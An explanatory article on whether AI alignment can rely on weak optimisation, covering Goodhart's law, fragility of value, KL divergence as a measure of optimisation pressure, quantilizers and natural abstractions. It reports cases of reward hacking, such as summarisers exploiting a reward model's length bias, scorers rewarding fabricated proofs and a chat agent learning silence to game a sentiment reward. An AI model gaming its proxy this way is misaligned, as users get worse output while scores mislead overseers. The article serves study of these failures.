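# Can AI alignment rely on weak optimisation? Approximate human concepts, imperfect targets and how hard a system may push

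## What does it mean to rely on weak optimisation?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Nobody can write down in full what people want, so developers train systems on stand-ins, such as scores from a second network trained on human judgements. Every stand-in is somewhat inaccurate, and how much that matters depends on how hard the system searches for whatever scores highest. Some alignment strategies rely, explicitly or implicitly, on the weak-optimisation assumption, which is the claim that an approximately learned human concept is a safe enough target because the system will not optimise it very hard.

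Much of the evidence comes from language models, which developers train in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of human writing, and learns many human concepts in the process. In reinforcement learning, the network produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and the training procedure makes highly rated outputs more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two outputs people will choose. For mathematics and code, it is often a program that checks the answer, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how such scorers fail.

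*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives a clear example of an approximate concept that works until a system optimises too hard against it. The researchers collected human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models to predict which summary a person would choose. These models captured the concept "good summary" fairly well. On news articles, which were not part of its training, the larger reward model agreed with human labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the shorter version higher in only 62.6% of cases, while other people preferred it in 76.4%. On posts whose writers were telling embarrassing stories rather than seeking advice, a smaller reward model usually scored a summary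 higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end.

The researchers then trained a range of summarising models against an earlier version of the reward model, varying the penalty on each for drifting from its starting point. The labellers liked the summaries better after light optimisation, but as optimisation grew heavier they liked them less and less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The reward model had errors from the start, but light optimisation was too weak to exploit them.

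The true objective is what people actually want. The labellers' preferences stand in for it here, although a few dozen hired labellers can't represent it exactly. The reward model is the proxy, the imperfect substitute that the system optimises. The base distribution is the spread of outputs before any selection, which here means the outputs of the model that training started from. Optimisation pressure is how far selecting for a high proxy score moves outputs from the base distribution, and there are several formal measures of it. The turning point is the level of pressure beyond which a higher proxy score means a worse result by the true objective, and overoptimisation is optimisation past that point.

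The point at which more optimisation starts to lower quality depends on the proxy as well as on the search. In a second test, the researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one that scored highest. They scored summaries with their reward models and, separately, with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a substantially lower level. The same amount of search can therefore be mild with a good proxy and far too much with a poor one.

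### The four claims

A developer who relies on weak optimisation needs four claims to be true together.

1. Fidelity: the system learns the human concept closely enough.
2. Use: that concept, and not something else, guides the system's behaviour.
3. Restraint: the system's search stays below the turning point.
4. Sufficiency: a system so restrained is still useful enough.

Fidelity, the claim that the network has learned human concepts accurately, is more plausible if those concepts are natural abstractions, meaning concepts that many different learning systems would arrive at. Whether the network uses them is a separate question, because it can represent a concept accurately and still act on another one. Training does not automatically distinguish a network that acts on the intended concept from one that does not. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed scorer can give a valid proof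 and a fabricated argument the same mark. Training then rewards a model that aims to be correct no more than one that aims to look correct.

The mildly optimised summarisers stayed restrained because the researchers imposed restraint, and the researchers knew where it stopped holding because they paid people to read the outputs. The easiest claim to forget is sufficiency, that weak optimisation is enough to produce useful results. A system under no optimisation pressure is perfectly restrained but gains nothing from the proxy. The sufficiency claim looks good for summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the output of a human-feedback model to the reference summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples. The claim is much less obvious for tasks such as original research, where the base distribution may almost never produce the useful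 answer.

Someone who gave each of the four claims an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole assumption 41%. But the claims are not independent, because lowering the pressure a system applies makes restraint easier to satisfy and sufficiency harder. If a system applies pressure k, needs at least pressure a to do its job acceptably, and reaches the turning point at pressure t, the assumption requires a ≤ k < t. No value of k works if a ≥ t. Better fidelity tends to raise t, which makes both restraint and sufficiency easier to satisfy, while a harder job raises a.

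### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general observation behind the turning point. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Neither version specifies the two things we would most like to know about the weak-optimisation assumption: how much pressure it takes, and whether the measure ends up merely uninformative or actively misleading.

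*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a more detailed account. In its basic model, a decision-maker cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so accepts every state of the world in which M reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse, and the paper distinguishes four ways this can happen. A low threshold does not protect equally against all of them.

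The regressional kind arises because M equals G plus noise, so selecting for M also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The team gets better players than it would by choosing at random, but not as good as their height suggests. If the noise is normally distributed, harder selection still yields more of the goal, but less than the metric indicates. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier statement of the scheme, denies that this is Goodhart's law at all. The objection is fair for present purposes, since there is no point beyond which harder selection yields less of the goal. But this depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a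 power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, metric and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

Weak optimisation looks like the natural remedy for extremal Goodhart, the kind in which the proxy tracks the goal across the ordinary range but fails outside it. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for, so the relation between reading and storm damage changes at the top of the scale. *Embedded Agency* adds that the change can be sharp, which makes it harder to foresee than regressional error. Typical outputs avoid the problem, and "optimizing too hard" takes a system out of the typical range. The summarisation researchers used their penalty partly for this reason, to keep outputs similar to those the reward model had trained on.

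In the causal kind, someone changes the metric in a way that does not affect the goal. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the metric without teaching them anything. For language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Weaker optimisation wastes less effort on such changes, but they still do not advance the goal.

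Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with goals of its own. The standard story, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. Restraint protects least against this kind of Goodhart. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, even weak selection by the second agent is enough to hijack the decision-maker's choice. If the second agent is the AI system itself, the claim of use fails because the system is pursuing something other than the concept, and and searching only mildly does not correct that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* leaves this kind out because the models in its experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, and it warns that its results may not hold for models capable of them.

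### Fragile value and the modest optimiser

The weak-optimisation assumption combines two lines of thought, the older of which is pessimistic. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. In his best-known illustration, a mind has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to repeat itself, so it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. In another, a mind has the right feelings but does not care whether they refer to anything, so it feels the joy of discovery without discovering anything. Yudkowsky held that more than one possible omission would be fatal on its own, but not that every omission would be.

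These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky says the essay states a conclusion that he defends in a large body of other writing. The mind that lacks boredom has the resources of its whole reachable universe and spends them on one optimum, a feature the thesis leaves out. The essay doesn't specify how much optimisation, or how large an error, would cause the ruin. The title of a later essay, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, raises the same question.

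The other line of thought starts from that gap. If small errors in the target are ruinous only under extreme optimisation, a weaker optimiser can work with a less exact target. One proposal is the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the top fraction of its options rather than always choosing the best. The argument for weaker optimisation works only if the target is nearly right. A system that aims to make paperclips will produce little that people value, however weakly it optimises. An assistant with a slightly skewed idea of honesty, by contrast, will give the same answer as one with the correct idea in most ordinary situations.

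*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) states the fragility thesis formally. Its model has a human value function and an agent value function over states of the world, a starting distribution over those states, and a number k for the agent's optimising power. At k = 0 the world follows the starting distribution. As k grows, probability concentrates on the states the agent values most. The paper calls the agent's values catastrophic if expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as k goes to infinity, whatever the starting distribution and method of optimisation. Because this definition concerns a limit, it leaves open what happens at any particular finite k, and the weak-optimisation assumption is a claim only about finite k.

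Their smallest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Humans assign a value of 0.9 to both trains running straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two outcomes with one needless turn, and 0 to a crash. The agent assigns the same values, except that it gives the crash 1.0. In the limit of strong optimisation, it crashes the trains. Now suppose, as a variation on the example, that a crash has a starting probability of 0.01 and each of the other outcomes 0.33, and that the agent uses what Cross and colleagues call a Boltzmann optimiser. This multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by e to the power of k times the agent's value for it, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The results are as follows.

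| Optimising power k | Expected value to the agent | Expected value to humans | Probability of a crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1% |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 82% |

Up to the turning point, near k = 9, an agent with a disastrous error in its values does people more good than no agent at all, which is what the defenders of modest optimisation have in mind. By k = 50, Yudkowsky's picture is right. The second row should worry the defenders somewhat, because where the average outcome is best, a crash is already six times as likely as it was at the start. Anyone who regards a crash as intolerable would have to stop well short of the turning point. They would also have to judge where to stop without the third column, which nobody can fill in outside a toy example, and the agent's own score wouldn't help because it rises all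 the way down the table.

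## How is optimisation pressure measured?

The number k in the railway example is a setting on one kind of optimiser. Other kinds have different settings, such as the size of the penalty when a model is trained not to drift, or the number of summaries when a procedure draws 2,048 and keeps the best. To compare optimisers, researchers usually ignore the mechanism and measure how far it moves the distribution of outputs, with KL divergence as the standard measure. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), for example, treats a cap on KL divergence from the base distribution as a cap on optimisation pressure.

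### KL divergence

Let Q be the base distribution and P the distribution after selection. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. With natural logarithms, which this section uses throughout, the unit is the nat. With logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If selection turns a fair coin into one that always lands heads, the divergence is log 2, which is 0.69 nats or exactly one bit.

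*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets the KL divergence in terms of an observer who sees a series of actions but does not know whether they came from the base distribution or the optimised system. If they came from the optimised system, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for this that the observer can expect to get from them.

The order of P and Q matters. If the optimised system sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, so any finite limit rules that action out. This is much of the measure's appeal for safety. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, another common way to compare distributions, does not provide this protection. Under a total variation limit, a system raises the probability only of actions that are optimal by the proxy, even when the base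 distribution is entirely trustworthy.

Aouad and colleagues prove that if output quality is normally distributed, K nats of optimisation pressure can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. One nat can therefore raise it by up to 1.4 standard deviations, and four nats by up to 2.8. Even a selector that knows the true quality cannot exceed this limit, and one that follows a flawed proxy gains less.

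### The pressure exerted by three procedures

Best-of-N means drawing N outputs from the base distribution and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. To find its cost, describe each output by its rank u, the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. Under the base distribution u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. Since the average of log u is −1/N, the result is

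log N − (N−1)/N.

This comes to about 3.6 nats for N = 100, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 6.6 for the 2,048 summaries. Each tenfold increase in sampling adds roughly 2.3 nats, so applying strong pressure with best-of-N takes a lot of compute.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although several earlier papers had treated it as exact. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs. The true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The derivation above assumes that no two draws coincide, which is nearly true of long texts because each one is improbable. The assumption fails for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", where the formula was well above the true divergence even at N of about 20.

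Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser when the base distribution consists of actions a human might take. If it samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, every output in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before. The log ratio is therefore log(1/q) for each of these outputs, and its average, the KL divergence from the base distribution, is also log(1/q). If the cutoff falls within a group of tied outputs, the divergence is somewhat lower, so log(1/q) is an upper bound in general. With q = 0.01 it is 4.6 nats, one nat more than best-of-100. The quantilizer always picks from the top 1%, whereas the best of 100 draws falls outside it about 37% of the time.

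The Boltzmann optimiser of the railway example has the formula

P(x) = Q(x) · e^(k · proxy(x)) / Z,

where Z is the rescaling factor. Its cost in nats is k times the average proxy score under P, minus log Z. The formula may look arbitrary, but it is the exact solution to a standard training problem. When developers reward a model for its proxy score and subtract β times its KL divergence from the base, the best possible response is a Boltzmann optimiser with k = 1/β, as Beirami and colleagues note. A heavier penalty means a smaller k. It follows that no other distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher average proxy score. Real training only approximates this solution.

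### The railway junction, measured in nats

The same formulas can measure optimisation pressure in nats for the junction example from Cross and colleagues. Their theorems concern the limit as k grows without bound. The proxy's only error in this example is that it scores a crash above everything else. The table compares the base distribution used earlier, in which a crash has a probability of 1%, with a uniform distribution that gives each of the four states a probability of 25%.

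| k | KL in nats, crash starts at 1% | True value, crash starts at 1% | KL in nats, uniform base | True value, uniform base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 1.19 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 3.49 | 0.16 | 1.35 | 0.01 |

When the crash starts at 1%, the turning point near k = 9 corresponds to 0.66 nats. For a Boltzmann optimiser, the rate at which expected true value changes as k rises equals the covariance between true value and proxy score across the current distribution. More pressure therefore helps as long as states with higher proxy scores still tend to be better. As the two mediocre states lose probability, the covariance depends increasingly on the straight run and the crash, which the proxy ranks in the wrong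 order. The covariance reaches zero at the turning point and is negative afterwards.

With the uniform base distribution, the covariance is negative at k = 0, and any amount of optimisation lowers true value. In the row for k = 5, true value falls from 0.50 to 0.38 with the uniform distribution but rises from 0.66 to 0.79 with the other, even though the optimiser, the proxy and the pressure in nats are the same. If the three safe states stay equally likely, some optimisation helps when the starting probability of a crash is below 19%. If that probability is one in a million, true value keeps rising until about k = 40.

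Optimisation is therefore "weak" only relative to a base distribution. Anyone who says that a system optimises weakly has to specify that distribution and have grounds for thinking that it rarely produces the outcomes the proxy gets badly wrong. MIRI makes the same point about quantilizers, which depend strongly on the choice of base distribution. Optimisation can also be present at zero pressure. A base distribution of human actions includes many by people trying hard to get what they want, and KL divergence does not measure that effort.

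The other two procedures can run on the same junction, with the crash again starting at a probability of 1%. Best-of-N reaches its highest true value, 0.83, at N = 6, where the divergence is 0.80 nats (the formula's upper bound is 0.96). At N = 100, true value falls to 0.33 because there is a 63% chance that at least one draw is a crash, which the procedure then selects. A quantilizer with q = 0.34 keeps only the straight run and the crash. It has a true value of 0.87, a 2.9% chance of a crash and a divergence of 1.08 nats. A Boltzmann optimiser with the same divergence has a true value of 0.77 and a 14% chance of a crash.

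That last comparison shows that two systems under equal pressure, with the same base distribution and the same proxy, can differ in whether they are acceptable. This ought to worry anyone who hopes to state a safe limit in nats. The Boltzmann optimiser has a slightly higher average proxy score than the quantilizer (0.91 against 0.90), as it must, because it pushes hardest on whatever scores highest, which here is the error. The quantilizer treats everything above its cut alike. One example can't show that quantilizers are better in general, and this one favours them by putting the cut in the ideal place.

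### Pressure adds up across stages

Most measurements of optimisation pressure cover one stage of selection, but a deployed language model has usually been through several. Training shifts its outputs towards a high score, the developers choose which of their trained models to release, and software may then sample several answers and show the user the best. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes training on human feedback as moving selection that could happen at run time into training. A developer can also apply the same preference at both stages.

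When Boltzmann optimisers with the same proxy are applied in sequence, their k values add, because multiplying by e^(9 · proxy) twice is the same as multiplying by e^(18 · proxy) once. Suppose a training team stops at k = 9, the turning point for the junction, and a second team then applies another k = 9 at run time. Together they reach k = 18, where true value has dropped from 0.82 to 0.76 and the chance of a crash has risen from 6% to 15%. The KL divergences do not add in this way. The training team measures 0.66 nats from the base distribution. The second team measures only 0.13 nats from the trained model it received, and may conclude that it has done very little. The total divergence from the base distribution is 1.11 nats, well above the 0.79 nats obtained by adding the two measurements.

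Best-of-N behaves the same way. Taking the best of ten outputs, each already the best of ten, amounts to best-of-100. Each stage alone measures at most 1.4 nats, but together they can reach 3.6. This can happen in practice. Beirami and colleagues mention that the developers of the language model Llama 2 fine-tuned it on best-of-N outputs, and anyone who runs best-of-N on a model trained like that is compounding two stages of selection.

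The pressure from choosing among finished models is harder to measure, because developers select a whole model rather than an output. If they train ten and release the one with the highest proxy score, the selection adds at most 1.4 nats, measured over the distribution of models they might have released. That may be small compared with the pressure of training, but it tends to favour whichever model gains the most from errors in the proxy. The divergence between one model and its base also doesn't include this selection pressure.

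### What a small divergence can hide

KL divergence is an average, and an act that is rare both before and after optimisation contributes very little to it. If an act's probability rises from a to b, the least divergence that can accompany the change is

b · log(b/a) + (1 − b) · log((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this bound for the probability that a model solves a mathematical problem, but it applies equally to the probability of a disaster. Raising the chance of a crash from 1% to 6% requires only 0.06 nats. Raising the chance of some act ten-thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a hundred, requires about 0.08 nats. A model that learns to open every answer with a harmless greeting, which it used to produce once in a thousand times, has moved 6.9 nats.

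A KL limit protects better against outputs that are extremely unlikely to begin with. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for strings of text that a reward model would score unusually high. The best one they found was so improbable under an ordinary chat model (its log-probability was about −1,340) that producing it just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise average reward by only about 0.03. A KL limit would strongly discourage that. But the divergence required rises only with the logarithm of an output's rarity, so outputs that are merely unusual require much less. Whether an optimiser gains by producing them depends on how large the proxy's errors are on those outputs, which is the question of heavy-tailed error.

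A stricter measure is the largest factor by which optimisation multiplies the probability of any output. *when to use quantilization* uses this ratio instead of an average. The ratio is at most 1/q for a quantilizer and at most N for best-of-N, so best-of-100 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million act to at most one in ten thousand. The bound for a Boltzmann optimiser is much looser and grows exponentially with k. Rényi divergences are a family of measures between the average and the maximum, and they give more weight to large ratios as their order increases. The bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) imply that best-of-100 applies at most 3.6 nats of optimisation pressure by the ordinary measure, 3.9 by the Rényi divergence of order 2, and 4.6 by the maximum. The choice of measure therefore matters little for best-of-N,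 but it can matter a great deal for a trained model, because a limit on average divergence sets no useful limit on the ratio for a rare act.

Developers often want a system to stay close to people they trust, but they measure its distance from the base distribution, which is a model that imitates people. Cohen and colleagues point out that the distance from the people can be infinite while the distance from the imitator is tiny. If the people would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a small probability because it can't rule it out, an optimiser can take that action and still stay close to the imitator.

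Their experiment suggests that this happens in practice. They trained an agent, with the language model Mixtral as its base, to play a teacher in a chat, and rewarded it when the student's replies had positive sentiment. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole chat, the teacher learned to say nothing, which kept the student silent too. With 10 nats it stayed silent only some of the time. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does in only about one chat in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often. The agent's behaviour was therefore probably further from that of real people than from the base model's imitation of them.

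Most of the divergence from the base model came at the beginning. After a few empty replies, the base model gave further empty replies a high probability, so staying silent added little divergence. When the researchers lengthened the chat without raising the total budget, the divergence per token (a token is a word or piece of a word) fell, but silence was about as frequent as before under the 10-nat budget and more frequent under the 20-nat budget. They conclude that developers should look at the total divergence over a whole episode, because a low figure per token may only mean that the episode was long.

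## How closely do learned concepts match human ones?

How hard a system can safely optimise a proxy depends on how accurate the proxy is. Developers can choose a better proxy, but they do not write a language model's concepts, which form in pretraining because they help the network predict text. Supporting the fidelity claim therefore requires a reason to think that concepts useful for predicting text are roughly the ones people have.

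### Why prediction might lead to human concepts

The best-known reason to expect a match is alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that a short summary of a system is often enough to predict what matters about it, that many different learning systems arrive at the same summaries, and that human concepts are among them.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a critical review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, because noise swamps their effects before they reach it. The cat's position and direction do affect the mouse, and would affect most other creatures nearby whatever their aims. Different systems therefore have reason to keep the same information and discard the rest. Wentworth's mathematical version identifies the information they keep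 with redundant information, which an observer can recover from many separate parts of a system. The speed of a turning gear is redundant in this sense because an observer can work it out from any small patch of the gear, whereas the velocity of one particular atom can't be recovered from distant patches.

In a standard example, people see five photographs of trees, then five more of which only some show trees. They usually pick the right ones, even if they couldn't define "tree". The first five photographs would also fit many other categories, so people must start with a fairly small set of candidates. Some networks seem to find the same categories. Chan and colleagues mention image generators that represent trees internally and the game-playing system AlphaZero, which developed chess concepts that human players use.

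Their breakdown includes the claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, which matters a good deal for weak optimisation. A system could track a gear's speed, its temperature or any weighted mixture of the two, but under the hypothesis hardly any system uses the mixtures. If that is right, a learner that comes close to a human concept ends up with the concept itself, because there is no slightly different abstraction for it to learn instead. If abstractions form a continuum, the learner can settle on a slightly different concept, and it is mainly in this case that the search needs to be weak.

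### Alignment by default

In 2020 Wentworth applied the hypothesis to human values in an argument he called "alignment by default". He asked whether ordinary machine learning might produce an aligned system without any special method for alignment. The argument has three steps.

1. A network that learns to predict data about people does better if it has a simple internal representation of what they value, just as it does better with one for trees.
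2. Developers then train the network on human data about what people want, such as ratings. These data are noisy. The model that fits them best is a model of the process that produced them, including the raters' haste and blind spots.
3. A network trained from scratch would tend towards that process. A pretrained network already represents human values, can reuse the representation cheaply, and finds that it fits most of the data. Training therefore picks up the values and not the data-collection process.

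Wentworth estimated a 70% or so chance that a simple representation of values exists and, if it does, a 10–20% chance of achieving alignment by this path. His overall estimate was about 10%, within the 7–14% range that comes from multiplying the two. He considered the path plausible but did not expect it to work.

The data must also be good enough to single out human values from the other concepts in the network, but not so extensive that modelling the data-collection process becomes worthwhile. A toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates both limits. Suppose a learner selects whichever explanation of its labels needs the fewest bits, counting both the explanation and the corrections for its mistakes. Human values predict 95% of the labels, a simpler rival such as "what sounds kind" predicts 90%, and a detailed model of the raters predicts 99%. If the rival is 100 bits shorter than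 the values, the learner switches from the rival to the values after about 550 labels. If the model of the raters is 10,000 bits longer than the values, the learner switches to that model after about 49,000 labels, so collecting more data than that makes the target worse.

More careful rating would raise the upper edge, to about 165,000 labels if the values predicted 98% of them. But internet pretraining data contains a lot about what people approve of when asked, so the raters may be easy for a pretrained network to model too. If modelling them takes only 500 extra bits, the upper edge falls to about 2,400 labels. Real training doesn't count bits like this, so these figures indicate only the direction of each effect.

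Wentworth hoped that AI systems would learn a basically correct concept of human values, not just an approximate one. Readers objected that training might leave a system pursuing a rough approximation of the intended goal. He answered that this is much less likely if the goal is a natural abstraction, because a wide range of predictive systems should then learn it basically correctly. If he is right, limiting optimisation matters much less. Someone who relies on weak optimisation can accept a less accurate concept than Wentworth could, but they give up his reason for expecting an accurate one and need another reason to think the error is small.

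His rough test for a natural abstraction is whether people can usually tell what someone means from a few examples. He thought human values obviously pass, while evolutionary fitness might not. The test seems generous, because it only shows that people share a concept, and people have similar brains and lives. Chan and colleagues likewise regard agreement between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

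### Natural or merely convergent?

Chan and colleagues think the agenda is worthwhile, but they found that its theorems did not support its main claims. No theorem showed that different systems learn the same abstractions or that abstractions are discrete. The definitions also depend on how one divides a system into variables. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions carry redundant information, since each position reveals which side the other particle is on. This redundancy disappears when the same particles are described by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The theory also does not cover how a system encodes its information. A network might contain complete information about human values in a form as hard to extract as an encrypted message.

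The reviewed experiments gave mixed results. Many image networks developed similar features. But separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently on later tasks, and small networks trained on a problem from group theory learned different representations even with the same architecture and data order.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems agree on concepts almost entirely because they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. In its example, two programs play a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. Both programs must be short, and both can see the whole grid. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, so it benefits from the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". The other scores points for a black central square and a white rim, so it has no use for those concepts. The two programs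 would divide the grid differently even though they share the same world and senses.

Wentworth replied that the hypothesis does not require similar senses. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He agreed that a failure to converge under different goals or constraints would count against the hypothesis if the systems had developed fairly general capabilities. A program for a grid game lacks such capabilities, so the example does not refute the hypothesis. But his condition is awkward for the weak-optimisation assumption, because it makes agreement most likely in highly capable, general systems, which can also search hardest for the remaining errors.

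*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay of May 2026, takes a position between these two. It proposes that learning systems under similar pressures in similar environments converge on the same concepts, just as sharks and dolphins look alike because both have to move fast through water. Such convergence is real, but it depends on particular conditions. The shark's shape depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, have a very different shape. A concept that people and networks share may similarly depend on a feature of the architecture or the training, and the agreement may break when that feature changes or when optimisation becomes strong.

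The essay applies this to the language model Claude Opus 3, whose behaviour has led some people to think that training found a general and perhaps natural concept of goodness. A more powerful system could probably rely on a natural concept, but a merely convergent one may match the human concept in very many respects and still fail once a system optimises it strongly. One reader replied that the pressures to predict well and to use few resources are nearly universal, so many convergent concepts are natural after all. The reader still guessed that human goodness is not a natural abstraction, but allowed that it might be one for a system whose task is to predict people.

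Under both hypotheses, a model trained on human writing would agree with people on ordinary moral questions, so no amount of such agreement can show which hypothesis is right. The useful evidence comes from changing the learner or from searching for cases where it disagrees with people.

### Do networks converge on the same representations?

Several studies compare the internal representations of different networks. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space, so that similar inputs lie close together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main measure looks at the k nearest neighbours of each item in two networks:

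score = average over items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the neighbours of item i in networks A and B. A score of 1 means that the networks agree on every neighbour. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues counted a Wikipedia picture and its caption as the same item.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, even though neither kind had seen the other's data. They suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and networks favour simple solutions. They also confirmed an earlier finding that the distances between colours in language models resemble the distances people perceive. But agreement between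 language and vision models reached only 0.16, on a scale where chance gives about 0.01 and the maximum is 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of agreement rise with network size even when the representations have nothing in common. On some measures, wider networks score higher by chance. Deeper networks can also score higher by chance, because researchers compare more pairs of layers and report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing between items, recalculated the score each time, and counted only agreement beyond what shuffling produced. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared from measures of overall geometry. Networks still agreed on which items were neighbours,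 but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixed two differences. Besides differing in scale, the local measure was based on which items were related, whereas the global measures were based on distances. They therefore built a global measure that doesn't compare distances. It links all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of connections and counts how many links the two networks share. After the same correction for chance, agreement on links rose with model capability, just as agreement on neighbours did. At both scales, agreement weakened as they required the distances to match more closely.

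A shortage of alternatives can also make two networks look alike. If a collection contains only one other car, both networks will choose it as the nearest neighbour of a car. With millions of items, a vision model may choose a car in the same pose and a language model a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) by enlarging the collection from 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions to 15 million. Vision–language agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone does not explain the fall. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, vision–language agreement stayed stable, which indicates that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

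Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether agreement with vision models rises with capability. On reasoning benchmarks, newer models departed from the earlier trend, and their agreement with vision models levelled off. On two older measures of language ability, the trend partly continued. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at 100–250 words. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models on a measure that mainly reflects broad layout, and 51–58% on a measure of the full ordering of distances.

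These results conflict less than they seem, because the studies use different standards of agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that models can share neighbours without having the same distances between items, while convergence on a common model in the idealised theory of Huh and colleagues would require the distances to match too. For a system that optimises a concept, the detail probably matters more than the categories. Light selection mostly requires telling good candidates from plainly bad ones, and broad agreement may be enough for that. Heavy selection chooses among many candidates that already score well, so small differences in ordering decide the result.

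It is also unclear how much of the agreement reflects the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that networks with random, untrained weights resembled one another more than trained ones did, so much of the similarity came from their shared architecture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of what generates their data, but disputes that this shows a single underlying reality. Even a very broad dataset consists of what people chose to photograph, measure and write down. This weakens the claim about a single reality more than the claim that models learn human concepts, because data filtered through human interests are the right data for learning those concepts. But the filtering also makes it harder to infer that a learned concept would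 survive a change of training.

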